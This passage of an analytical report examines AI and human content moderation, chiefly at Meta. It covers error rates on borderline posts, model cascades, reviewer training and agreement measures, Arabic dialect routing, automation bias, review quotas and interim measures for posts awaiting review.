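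Meta also says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only after it has consistently done better than current methods. If the experienced reviewers' decisions count as the correct answers, no model can score higher than they do, so the test cannot show that a model is better than they are. It can show that a model comes closer to their decisions than front-line reviewers do, which is a reason to replace front-line reviewers.

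Meta's early published results were large. One system caught twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which a review team had caught. User reports of accounts posing as the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. All of these areas involve people trying to deceive or sell, and a model that can compare thousands of accounts has an obvious advantage there over a person looking at one, so the results are weak evidence about satire or political criticism.

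In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

The Financial Times reported on 25 June that Meta plans to automate more than 90% of reviews for some types of content, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta replaced the first half of human review requests in 2025. If so, Meta had already automated half of these reviews before it announced its careful, gradual rollout in March.

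The Financial Times's sources said that the change would save Meta billions of dollars a year, which it wanted to invest in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality. It said its tests since March showed that language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. One insider told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Heise online reported that critics inside the company also said Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes.

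Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work, but it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not carry over to another, so Meta would have to repeat its comparison with human reviewers after the switch. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes as well as their skill. As fewer people review posts, Meta will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking the next model.

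In November, Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. Harrison Dupré, summarising that report, writes that some moderation teams had shrunk to about half their former size. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Staff said the systems handled nuance especially badly in languages other than English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, a summary by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com (2026), reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Meta denied political bias and repeated the figures of 13% and 10%.

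Neither side's evidence settles the question. Employees who deal with complaints see mostly failures, and they have reason to fear for their jobs. A monitoring group's count of takedowns depends on how many people know to contact it, and it does not separate language models' decisions from others. Meta chose the test behind its own figures. An independent check of a random sample of decisions, with separate results for each language and for borderline posts, would be better evidence than all of this.

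TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The company says automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. The remainder could still be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The percentage also covers only removals, so it excludes cases where a reviewer correctly leaves up a satirical video.

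### Why an average cannot settle the question

A model could make 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall, the figure Meta gives, and still do much worse on borderline posts. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes in a test, 70 on easy posts and 30 on borderline ones. A model that makes 42 mistakes on the easy posts and 45 on the borderline ones makes 87 in total, which is 13% fewer, but it makes 50% more mistakes than the reviewers on the borderline posts.

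Real error rates do vary this much between kinds of post. Majumdar and colleagues also tested 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labelled. The published scores imply that Gemini 3.5 was wrong on about 12% of these posts and about 2.4% of the random ones. A platform that knew only the 2.4% figure would badly underestimate how often the model fails near the boundary of a rule.

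Whether people should judge the hard posts depends on how well they judge those posts in particular. In the following invented example, 95% of posts are easy and 5% are hard. People do worse than the model on the easy posts, perhaps because the work is monotonous, but better on the hard ones.

| Who decides | Mistakes on easy posts | Mistakes on hard posts | Mistakes on all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
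| Model decides everything | 2% | 40% | 3.90% |
| People decide everything | 4% | 25% | 5.05% |
| Model decides easy posts, people decide hard ones | 2% | 25% | 3.15% |

The model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall (last column, first two rows), but sending the hard posts to people would reduce the mistakes from 390 to 315 in every 10,000 posts. The overall comparison alone therefore doesn't justify dismissing the reviewers. If people instead erred on 45% of the hard posts, the model should decide those as well.

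The benefit of human review depends on finding the hard posts. If the platform sends 500 of the 10,000 posts to people but only half of those are hard, the total is about 358 mistakes, and the platform gets less than half of the possible improvement. If it picks the 500 posts at random, only about 25 are hard, and the total is about 396 mistakes, slightly more than if the model decided everything. In this example, review reduces mistakes once about 12% of the posts sent to people are hard. That share is low, but the model's confidence alone may not identify the posts that people judge better, as the evidence on disagreement showed.

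None of the comparisons above gives all four error rates for a real platform. Levi and colleagues come closest because they report scores for both people and models on the same videos, but they did not separate easy videos from hard ones. Chou and colleagues could have reported how each model voted when the human judges were divided, although there would be no obvious correct answer to score those votes against.

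An average also doesn't show when mistakes happen. Meta reported that its false positives more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025 because of a bug. A reviewer who misunderstands a rule usually affects only the posts in one queue, while a fault in a model can affect every post at once. Human mistakes can also spread if they enter a matching bank, but a platform's thousands of reviewers are unlikely to all start making the same mistake at the same time.

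### Handing the queue to a second model

If the first model struggles with hard posts, a platform could send them to a better model instead of a person. In a system called a cascade, a cheap model examines everything and passes some of it to a more expensive one. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade for video at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Running a large model on hundreds of millions of new videos a day would cost too much, so a small model filters out those that look low-risk, and a large model that can interpret both images and text examines the rest.

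This design saves computing power, but it selects videos that look suspicious rather than those the small model classifies with low confidence. The large model can correct false alarms, but it never receives violations that the small model has discarded. If the small model passes on 90% of violating videos and the large model recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. Finding violations that look innocent, such as hatred expressed as a joke, would still require user reports or random checks.

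A second model, like a human reviewer, has to do well on the posts that the first model escalates, whatever its average accuracy. In the example above, suppose that a second model errs on 30% of the hard posts, compared with 40% for the first model and 25% for human reviewers. The system would then make 340 mistakes in every 10,000 posts, down from 390 with the first model alone but still more than the 315 with human reviewers.

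In the study by Levi and colleagues, reviewing a video cost about 65 cents with a person and 2 cents with a cheap model. At those prices, reviewing the 500 hard posts would cost about $325 with people and $9 with the model, so using people would prevent the last 25 mistakes for about $13 each. That is very little for a candidate's speech before an election, but it may be too much for a mildly rude comment. If the second model erred on fewer than 25% of the hard posts, it would be both cheaper and more accurate than the reviewers.

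A second model is most useful when the first has misread a post, because a more capable model may read it correctly. It helps much less when both models lack the same fact, such as who wrote a slur. A second model with access to the thread, the user's earlier posts and a news search might find that fact, but so might a human reviewer with the same access. A fair test would give the model and the reviewer the same information. Many comparisons, including those on Bluesky and AOL, gave the models or the users only the post.

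Two models may also make the same mistakes. In the Turkish test, GPT-4.1 and Llama both flagged many of the same harmless jokes. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two open models from different companies, usually gave a post the same label. If their mistakes also overlap, a second model will often repeat the first one's error.

When these two models disagreed, they often relied on different parts of Bluesky's policy. Gemma would label a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen would label it safe, citing an exception. A third model could break the tie, but the result would depend on which part of the policy it happened to apply. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide whether the exception applies, after which a model may be able to follow that decision in similar cases.

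The choice of second model also matters. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, had a much lower F1 score on the random Bluesky posts than the general model it was built from (0.14 against 0.44). Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

### Legitimacy as well as accuracy

Even a model that made fewer mistakes than people on hard posts might not be the right judge of them. In 2024, Tao Huang proposed that platforms should use language models less to maximise accuracy and more to make moderation legitimate, by justifying decisions and letting users take part in them. He distinguishes easy cases, which have a correct answer that should be reached quickly, from hard ones, where values conflict or the meaning depends on culture, so informed people may still disagree after they have all the facts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes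 a framework in which software should decide the easy cases and a model should give reasons that help human experts decide the hard ones.

Barnoy's results support the premise. A user who calls a comment toxic but would leave it up understands the comment but disagrees with the moderator about how much unpleasantness a comment section should tolerate. More training data will not reveal a correct threshold. On this view, a model that matched the professional moderators perfectly would only enforce their threshold more consistently, and users could still reasonably ask who chose it and why.

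One reply is that human review is often not very legitimate either. A contractor who spends a few seconds on a post, gives no reasons and never hears from the user offers little that a model could not. According to research on procedural justice that Barnoy cites, people care about having a say, neutral treatment and an explanation. A language model can write an explanation for each of a million decisions, which no team of reviewers could do. Aswad and colleagues call for independent, transparent oversight whether people or AI systems moderate.

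An explanation helps only if it gives the real basis for the decision. Chance and Chang found that models explaining their verdicts on slurs repeated the wording of their instructions, and that Gemma and Qwen could each cite a rule for opposite conclusions. People also invent reasons after the fact. But a platform can question a reviewer about a decision, and the reviewer can admit that the rule makes no sense in that case and raise the problem with whoever wrote the rule. A model can also flag an unclear policy, as Bachar and colleagues proposed, but a person still has to read the flag.

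The disagreement is therefore about which decisions people must be responsible for. If a person must decide every hard case, platforms must keep enough skilled reviewers for all of them, even where a model would make fewer mistakes. Models could decide most borderline posts if people only have to set the rules, explain them publicly and settle contested cases. This second approach is easier to defend when a post is hard because a fact is missing or the wording is obscure, since users then mostly want an accurate decision. It is harder to defend for a protest slogan or an attack on a politician, because the platform is choosing what people may say and somebody should have to answer for that choice.

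## What training and working conditions do reviewers need?

To decide whether a joke or a protest slogan breaks the rules, a reviewer needs to know the rules, understand the language and the local politics, see the whole post, and have time to ask someone when the answer is unclear. In several cases that reached the Oversight Board, trained reviewers reacted to the words themselves and removed a post that an exception in the rules allowed.

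### The "two buttons" meme

On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating man has to choose between two red buttons. The user had replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The joke is that the two statements contradict each other.

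According to the Oversight Board, one reviewer decided that the meme was hate speech, and another decided that it broke a separate rule on cruel and insensitive posts. Facebook removed it under the second rule. When the user appealed, Facebook decided that the hate speech rule applied instead, but did not tell the user. Facebook argued that the cartoon character might be embracing the two statements as easily as condemning them. In 2021 the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. A majority thought that the meme mocked the Turkish government's position, while a minority found the user's purpose too unclear to excuse a harmful generalisation about Armenians.

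The Board doubted that reviewers had the time and resources to judge satire. It made several recommendations, which Meta followed to very different degrees.

| What the Board asked for | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Let reviewers get background from local teams | Wrote satire guidelines for specialist teams |
| Give reviewers time to consult those teams | Announced no extra time |
| Encourage reviewers to escalate when unsure about satire | Announced no new incentive |
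| Publish the exception for satire | Added it to seven policy areas |
| Let users say in an appeal that an exception applies | Let users add context to any appeal from 2023 |
| Give those appeals priority for human review | Was still assessing this at the end of 2025 |

Meta's *Comment Related to Armenian People and the Armenian Genocide* (2023) records the company's first reply, from June 2021. Meta promised its regional and escalation teams a framework for judging satire, but said it could not immediately extend this to ordinary reviewers. It feared that they would escalate more posts, work more slowly and draw attention away from the most severe violations. The academics, comedians and satirical publications Meta had consulted stressed that people with cultural knowledge should review humour.

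In early 2022, Meta (2022) marked the recommendation as complete "in part". Its update mentioned guidelines for escalation teams but did not mention access, time or incentives for anyone else. In the same update, Meta rejected a request to consider social and political context in ordinary bullying reviews, because this would make decisions too subjective and inconsistent. Its escalation teams already routinely considered such context.

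Under this division of labour, a satirical post gets a contextual reading only if somebody escalates it, which does not always happen. Meta reviewed a cartoon celebrating the violent removal of ethnic Serbs from the Croatian town of Knin many times and found no violation. The Oversight Board disagreed, and noted that nobody had sent the cartoon to Meta's specialised teams before the case reached the Board.

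Meta's reports do not show whether ordinary reviewers now handle satire better. In July 2023 an Instagram user posted an invented conversation in which Elon Musk answered racist and antisemitic statements with "Looking into this". Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations and restored it only after the Oversight Board raised the case. The Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) says that Meta reported carrying out the "two buttons" recommendation but published nothing to verify this.

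### Training and quality checks

Meta divides reviewers' training into pre-training, hands-on learning and continuing training. Hands-on training usually means judging old posts for which the trainer already knows the correct decision. If every practice post that contains a slur is a violation, trainees will learn to remove slurs on sight. They also need posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and pairs of posts that differ only in the detail that decides the case.

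Some training is now more specific. After a case about a Pakistani political candidate accused of blasphemy, Meta added regional examples and a final assessment to its training on such accusations. But guidance on exceptions is still weak. In 2026, after two cases about videos of sexual harassment on buses in India and Brazil, the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* again called for clearer instructions to reviewers on posts that raise awareness of abuse. Training materials can also fall behind the rules. A review Meta completed in 2021 found two pieces of outdated guidance, although the company thought they had affected few decisions.

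After training reviewers, a company can check their judgment in calibration sessions, where a group of reviewers judge the same posts separately and then discuss their reasons with a policy specialist. If they still disagree after hearing the specialist, the rule itself may need rewriting. A company can also mix test posts with known answers into the ordinary queue, but it needs to use many of them. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will usually score anywhere between about 82% and 98% on 50 test posts, so one month's score may be a poor measure of skill.

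Test posts with known answers work best for clear violations. On a borderline post, the answer may be just one specialist's opinion, and a reviewer who understands a joke better than that specialist will be marked wrong. Companies can reduce this problem by choosing difficult test posts from cases that specialists debated at length, and by grading reviewers on their reasons as well as their verdicts.

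Double review, in which two people judge the same post, reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations if both must agree before a post is removed. Meta once described such a system to the Oversight Board as part of its cross-check programme. A regional team reviewed the post first and could clear it alone, but removal also required the agreement of a second, specialised team. Suppose each team wrongly judges 10% of permitted posts to be violations and recognises 85% of actual violations, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both to agree cuts wrongful removals from 10% to 1% of permitted posts, but it also cuts the share of violations caught from 85% to about 72%.

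Companies that have two verdicts on each post can also measure how consistent their reviewers are. The simplest measure is the percentage of posts on which they agree, but two reviewers who clear almost everything will agree most of the time even if they judge carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, judge the same 100 posts.

| | B: violation | B: permitted |
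|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 12 | 8 |
| A: permitted | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 posts. Each of them calls 20% of the posts violations. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "violation" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of posts and "permitted" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

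The reviewers' agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect. Of the 28 posts that at least one of them called a violation, they agreed on 12. If each reviewer had instead called half of the posts violations, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. A manager who compares kappa between two queues should first check that violations are about equally common in both.

Agreement also depends on how detailed the question is. For a set of 10,000 tweets, *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (Zaghouani and Biswas, 2025) reports agreement of 0.86 on whether a tweet was offensive, but 0.71 on which kinds of target it attacked. Reviewers can also agree on a verdict for incompatible reasons. The two people who first judged the "two buttons" meme both found a violation but chose different rules, and a kappa calculated on "violation" or "permitted"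 would count them as agreeing.

A company can find such problems only if reviewers record their reasons. In one case, two reviewers removed a post that Meta's exception for reporting on dangerous organisations allowed. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why, because it requires reviewers to record only which rule a post breaks. Gizmodo reported that six moderators also left no reasons in a later set of cases about abortion posts. Meta said in 2022 that its systems did not record why a reviewer had left a post up either. It therefore had no ready way to count how often reviewers correctly applied the exceptions for satire or condemnation.

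A short menu of options such as "satire", "condemns the quoted words" or "cannot tell without more context" would help, because a reviewer could choose one in a few seconds and the trainer could use the answer. In late 2025 Meta launched the first version of a new system for measuring how precise its enforcement is and how well reviewers perform. The Board has asked for public results that people can compare across languages or regions. So far Meta has promised to share performance data with the Board as the system matures.

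Public reports show more about the size and makeup of the moderation workforce than about its skill. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff by official EU language, along with the staff's qualifications, training and support. Meta publishes similar information about its moderators for Turkey. These reports can show which languages have hardly any reviewers. But they leave out Arabic when they cover only official EU languages, though many people in Europe use it online. A count of French speakers also doesn't show how many know the slang of Abidjan, and a total of training hours doesn't show whether trainees practised on satire.

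### Matching reviewers to languages and dialects

Meta has told the Oversight Board that it assigns reviewers to markets by their language skills and knowledge of the local culture. Language alone is too broad a basis for assigning reviewers to Arabic content. Most Arabic speakers understand Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in schools and newspapers, but speakers of one regional dialect do not always understand another.

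In a 2022 review commissioned by Meta, the consultancy BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR listed two possible causes for Meta to investigate. Classifiers may have made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic, and posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect. BSR did not establish how many posts had gone to the wrong reviewers.

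The two causes can reinforce each other, because Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions. BSR thought the classifiers had probably learned the reviewers' errors. Meta missed more violations in Hebrew posts, for different reasons. Hebrew is more standardised than Arabic and its reviewers usually knew the local context, but Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis and had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew.

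Good routing also requires enough reviewers. On peak days in May 2021, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. A company that keeps only enough dialect speakers for a normal week will have to choose during a crisis between long delays and reviewers who only partly understand the posts. BSR advised Meta to work out how many reviewers it needed on standby, where, and in which languages.

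In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. The system also adjusts to changes in demand. Meta (2025) expects it to make enforcement more accurate, but its final progress report contains no error rates from before and after the change.

Research on Arabic datasets gives some reason to expect that reviewers would agree more often if they were assigned content in dialects they speak. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examined 15 datasets whose creators had assigned sentences to Arabic speakers at random, whatever their dialect. The researchers used software to score each sentence from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal, then calculated how often all the annotators of a sentence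 chose the same label at different score levels. In eight of the 12 datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech, sarcasm or sentiment, full agreement fell markedly as the sentences became more dialectal.

The fall was most consistent for harmless sentences. Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators must understand a whole sentence to be sure it is inoffensive, whereas a single familiar insult is enough for all of them to call it offensive. One comment in the data contained the standard Arabic for "you insect", and all three annotators labelled it as hate speech, whether or not they understood the rest. A moderator who only partly understands a post may similarly remove a joke because one word looks like an insult. Earlier work that the researchers cite is consistent with this, finding that annotators were more lenient about hate speech and more accurate about sarcasm in their own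 dialect.

This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not know which dialects the annotators spoke, and annotators can agree on a wrong answer. A direct test would give the same posts to native and non-native speakers of a dialect and compare their verdicts with those of a well-informed panel. Meta said in early 2022 that it had run an experiment on whether a reviewer's location affects accuracy on hate speech, and that it would brief the Board on the findings.

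Keleg and colleagues also propose reserving scarce dialect speakers for strongly dialectal posts and sending posts close to standard Arabic to any Arabic-speaking reviewer. Software then needs to identify the dialect of only the strongly dialectal posts, which is easier because they contain more distinctive words. In six of the 15 datasets, more than half of the sentences were close enough to standard Arabic for any Arabic speaker to review.

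Some sentences are valid in more than one dialect. In *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, the organisers asked three native speakers from each of ten countries whether each of 1,120 tweets was valid in a dialect of their country. A tweet could count as valid in several countries, and even speakers from the same country reached only moderate to substantial agreement. A system that routes posts to reviewers should therefore be able to list several suitable groups for the same post.

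### What the reviewer should see

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a political poem as a series of eight images. It criticised President Javier Milei's government and people's indifference, and urged readers to protest. The second image contained two slurs, for gay men and trans women, which the user used to address readers who thought the government's policies would not affect them. Meta's software flagged that image and sent it to a reviewer, who could not see the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the user's appeal.

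When the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta's policy experts looked at all eight images and restored the one that had been removed. The Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* concludes that a reviewer who saw only one image had virtually no chance of reaching the right verdict. The second review did not help because both reviewers lacked the same information, which more training in the slur policy would not have given them.

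The Board recommended that reviewers be able to see the whole post before deciding. In *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), Meta agreed only to assess the idea. It said that reviewers can judge many images without seeing the rest of the post, and that longer reviews could create backlogs. It might instead show whole posts only to teams that specialise in context. At the end of 2025, this assessment was still at an early stage.

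Meta could limit the delay by letting reviewers open the rest of a post only when they need it. If one review in ten takes an extra 20 seconds, the average review becomes two seconds longer. The same approach would work for the thread above a comment, the article it responds to and the user's recent posts. The reviewer should also see the exact rule with its exceptions, since an exception often decides a borderline case. Information about the speaker needs more care. It can show that a slur is friendly, but a reviewer who dislikes a politician may judge the politician's posts more harshly after seeing the name.

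Reviewers also need permission to act on what they see in a post. Meta generally tells ordinary reviewers not to infer a user's intent, because guessing invites bias and inconsistent decisions. They may consider intent if it is clear from the post itself, and Meta gave the Board the example of a user who writes "I denounce the use of" a slur. Poets and satirists rarely state their intent so explicitly. The Board wants Meta to trust reviewers to interpret posts, particularly since January 2025, when Meta made exceptions for slurs depend on clear intent.

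Meta's worry about consistency is reasonable, because two reviewers who are free to interpret a poem will disagree more often than two who look for banned words. But consistency doesn't help the poet if the rule produces the same wrong verdict every time. A company can allow interpretation and limit the inconsistency by asking reviewers to point to the words or images that reveal the intent, and to escalate the case if they find none.

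### Showing the reviewer the model's verdict

Software can also show reviewers the automated decision and the reasons for it. This might save time or draw attention to a detail they would have missed, but it might also cause automation bias.

The best experiment on professionals is in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 English posts each, in three blocks of 800. In one block, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, coloured labels marked the relevant words, for example "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and used each set of posts in all three conditions.

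Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. The general description made no difference to their speed, and most said afterwards that they looked at it only when in doubt. The labels saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Nine of the 25 moderators became clearly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three slower moderators had started with the labelled block, so they may still have been getting used to the unfamiliar posts. Most moderators (84%) preferred the version with labels.

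The researchers deliberately included mistakes in each block. Ten percent of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% were violations that came with a wrong explanation in the assisted conditions. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy overall or on either of these groups. This is encouraging because automation bias should have caused more wrongful removals there.

The result is weaker evidence about borderline posts. Because 90% of the posts were violations, a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%, measured against crowdworkers' labels. Each condition had about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so a rise of two or three percentage points in wrongful removals could have gone unnoticed. People wrote the explanations, so they were also better than what software could produce at the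 time. A newer language model may explain its decisions more fluently, even when they are wrong.

People with less experience may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful. They also cite research showing that non-professionals often change their opinion of a post over time without new information. An experiment on automation bias therefore needs a comparison group that judges the posts twice without seeing the model's verdict.

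Overall accuracy can conceal automation bias, as an invented example shows. Software flags 100 posts, of which 60 are violations and 40 are permitted.

| How reviewers work | Permitted posts wrongly removed | Violations missed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model's verdict | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| With the model's verdict | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The total hardly changes, but wrongful removals rise by 60%. A platform that had adopted human review to protect satire would be protecting less of it.

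One compromise is to let reviewers decide first and then show them the model's verdict. If the two differ, the reviewer can reconsider. The platform records the reviewer's answers before and after, so it can count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the verdict and how often they abandoned a right answer. This takes longer than showing the verdict from the start, so it makes most sense for posts that are likely to be borderline. For routine violations such as obvious spam, showing the verdict from the start saves a second or two and is probably worthwhile. Reviewers doing quality checks, such as random audits, should not see the verdict at all.

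Showing reviewers a post's context helps them in a different way from showing them a model's verdict. The seven missing images of the Argentine poem would have given the reviewers a reason to keep the post. A model's classification of the second image as hateful would only have repeated the mistake that sent the post to them.

### Speed, quotas and disturbing material

Meta cited slower review as a reason for caution about satire in 2021 and about whole posts in 2025. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) reports more than 7.3 million appeals on Facebook and Instagram in four weeks of February 2024. If people reviewed all of them, ten extra seconds on each would add over 20,000 hours of work. Extra time therefore has to go to the posts that need it.

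A quota can keep moderators from consulting local experts. At 18.14 seconds a post, a moderator would judge about 1,390 posts in seven hours of continuous work. A five-minute conversation with an expert takes as long as 16 or 17 ordinary decisions. A moderator who had ten of these conversations in a shift would finish about 12% fewer posts, and a manager who looked only at the total would think the moderator was slow. The Oversight Board's request for incentives to escalate addresses this problem. A company could leave escalated posts out of the speed target, or count each one as several decisions. It would also need to check for unnecessary escalations, since a generous allowance could encourage moderators to escalate tedious posts.

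Time saved on easy posts can go towards some of this. The 1.34 seconds that coloured labels saved would add up to about half an hour over the same seven hours, enough for six five-minute conversations. The company decides whether reviewers get that half hour or a higher quota.

It is harder to say how much a given quota reduces accuracy. The fastest Snapchat moderator in the experiment averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest 45.03, but people differ in reading speed and experience, so comparing them would not show how hurrying affects the same person's accuracy. A company could find out by randomly assigning different quotas to teams for a few weeks and comparing their results on hidden test posts, with separate scores for satire and other exceptions. The same test posts would show whether accuracy falls during a shift, as it did among the radiologists.

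Repeated exposure to violence and abuse can also harm reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement does not show how common such harm is or how it affects accuracy. A distressed reviewer might remove a video early to avoid watching the rest, and miss the caption that condemns the violence. A reviewer who has become used to cruelty might leave up something that most people would find shocking. Blurring images, muting sound and regularly moving reviewers to other queues would reduce exposure, but reviewers still need to be able to look closely when a detail matters.

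Meta's plan to automate repetitive reviews of graphic material should spare the remaining reviewers some of the worst posts, but automation also removes the easy decisions, so the rest take longer on average. Suppose an easy post takes 10 seconds to review, a hard one takes 60, and 5% of posts are hard. The average is 12.5 seconds. If software takes over all the easy posts, the reviewers' average rises to 60 seconds, and a quota based on the old average would require almost five times as many decisions as they could properly make.

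## What should happen to a post while it waits for review?

A platform should take whichever provisional action is likely to do the least harm while a post waits for review. It should usually take down a probable threat of violence and leave up a probable political cartoon. Limiting a post's spread or covering it with a warning is sometimes better than either. The choice matters more as waits get longer, so a platform also has to decide which posts reviewers see first and when to stop adding to the queue.

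### Five interim measures

| While the post waits | Who bears the cost of delay | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | The people it targets or misleads, if it breaks the rules | The harm would be mild or slow, or the post is probably permitted |
| Limit its spread | The author, who loses readers and may not know why | The harm depends on reaching many people, as with a false war report |
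| Add a warning | Viewers, who have to click through, and the author, who loses some of them | The harm comes from seeing the post unprepared or believing it |
| Hold it before publication | Every author whose post the platform holds, including those who broke no rule | One view can do lasting harm, as with a home address or an intimate image |
| Remove it and review it later | The author and the audience, if the post is permitted | The harm would be serious and could happen within hours |

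Holding a post and removing it both keep it from readers. A held post cannot appear until a moderator decides, as with some of the AOL comments, but a removed post may not be reviewed unless its author appeals. Holding suits a small comment section with a moderator on duty. A platform with millions of posts a day could hold only a few narrow categories without making ordinary conversation impossible.

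Limiting a post's spread during the wait is often worse than one of the two alternatives, leaving the post up or removing it. Suppose that leaving it up has an expected harm of 100 and removing it has an expected harm of 60. If demotion cuts views by 80%, and both harms are proportional to views, the expected harm is 20% of 100 plus 80% of 60, or 68. Under these assumptions, the result always falls between the other two, so the platform could do at least as well by choosing the less harmful one. Demotion can be the best choice when some views matter more than others, or when removal does extra harm, such as a penalty on the account. For example, an author's followers may get most of the value from a post, while strangers who see it as a recommendation do most of the spreading.

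Outside the United States, some of Meta's systems demote some posts that may be misinformation while they wait for an outside fact-checker, and others only add them to the fact-checkers' queue, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. Whether a post is demoted depends partly on the country and the language.

A warning can prevent some harm while still letting people choose to see the post, but it doesn't protect someone whose address the post reveals. It also has to appear quickly. Meta's "High Risk" label for deceptive media can't serve as an interim warning because only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it, and only after human review.

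### A threat and a cartoon

The rule used earlier to choose posts for review also applies to a post while it waits. The platform should leave the post up or take it down, whichever has the lower expected harm. In the earlier examples, the possible threat with a 0.40 probability of breaking the rules should come down, and the political cartoon with a 0.60 probability should stay up.

Those harms cover the whole life of a post, but an interim measure lasts only until the review ends. Suppose a possible threat names a person, a street and a time this evening. Nearly all the harm it could do would happen within hours, and if it turns out to be a joke between friends, removing it will have kept the joke offline for one evening. A cartoon about this morning's parliamentary debate is unlikely to hurt anyone overnight, but by tomorrow much of its audience will have lost interest. The wait therefore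 strengthens the case for removing the possible threat and for leaving up the cartoon. German copyright law similarly requires platforms to keep likely parody online, in general, until they have dealt with the complaint.

Violent words alone do not distinguish a credible threat from rhetoric. Meta's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) describes an Amharic comment that called the leader of Eritrea a Nazi and said he "should be eliminated". The quoted words give no time, place or means. A platform could provisionally remove only posts that give such details or name a private person the author might be able to reach. It should also review these posts first, because removing a threat does not stop the person who made it and may hide it from the person in danger.

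### Which posts reviewers see first

Facebook's reviewers once looked at reported posts largely in chronological order. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the change to the current system, which ranks posts by severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of a violation. Meta later wrote that reviewers often spent too much time on reports of minor or clearly permitted posts under the old system.

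The simplest way to combine the three factors is to multiply them. The figures in this example are invented.

| Post | Probability of a violation | Severity | Expected views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude comment | 0.9 | 1 | 500 | 450 |
| Possible incitement | 0.3 | 20 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Satirical video | 0.1 | 5 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Reviewers see the satirical video first, even though it is probably permitted. Being reviewed early does its author no harm if the video stays up during the wait and the reviewer understands the joke. The rude comment almost certainly violates the rules but may never reach a reviewer.

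*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) described how Meta ranked posts at the time. Meta had many risk models, some trained on reviewers' past decisions and others made up of simple rules about phrases. Their scores were not comparable, since 0.8 from a nudity model might mean something quite different from 0.8 from a hate speech model. Meta had first given each kind of violation a fixed share of the reviewers, then switched to a single general model, which was more accurate overall but less precise about particular violations and slow to detect new ones.

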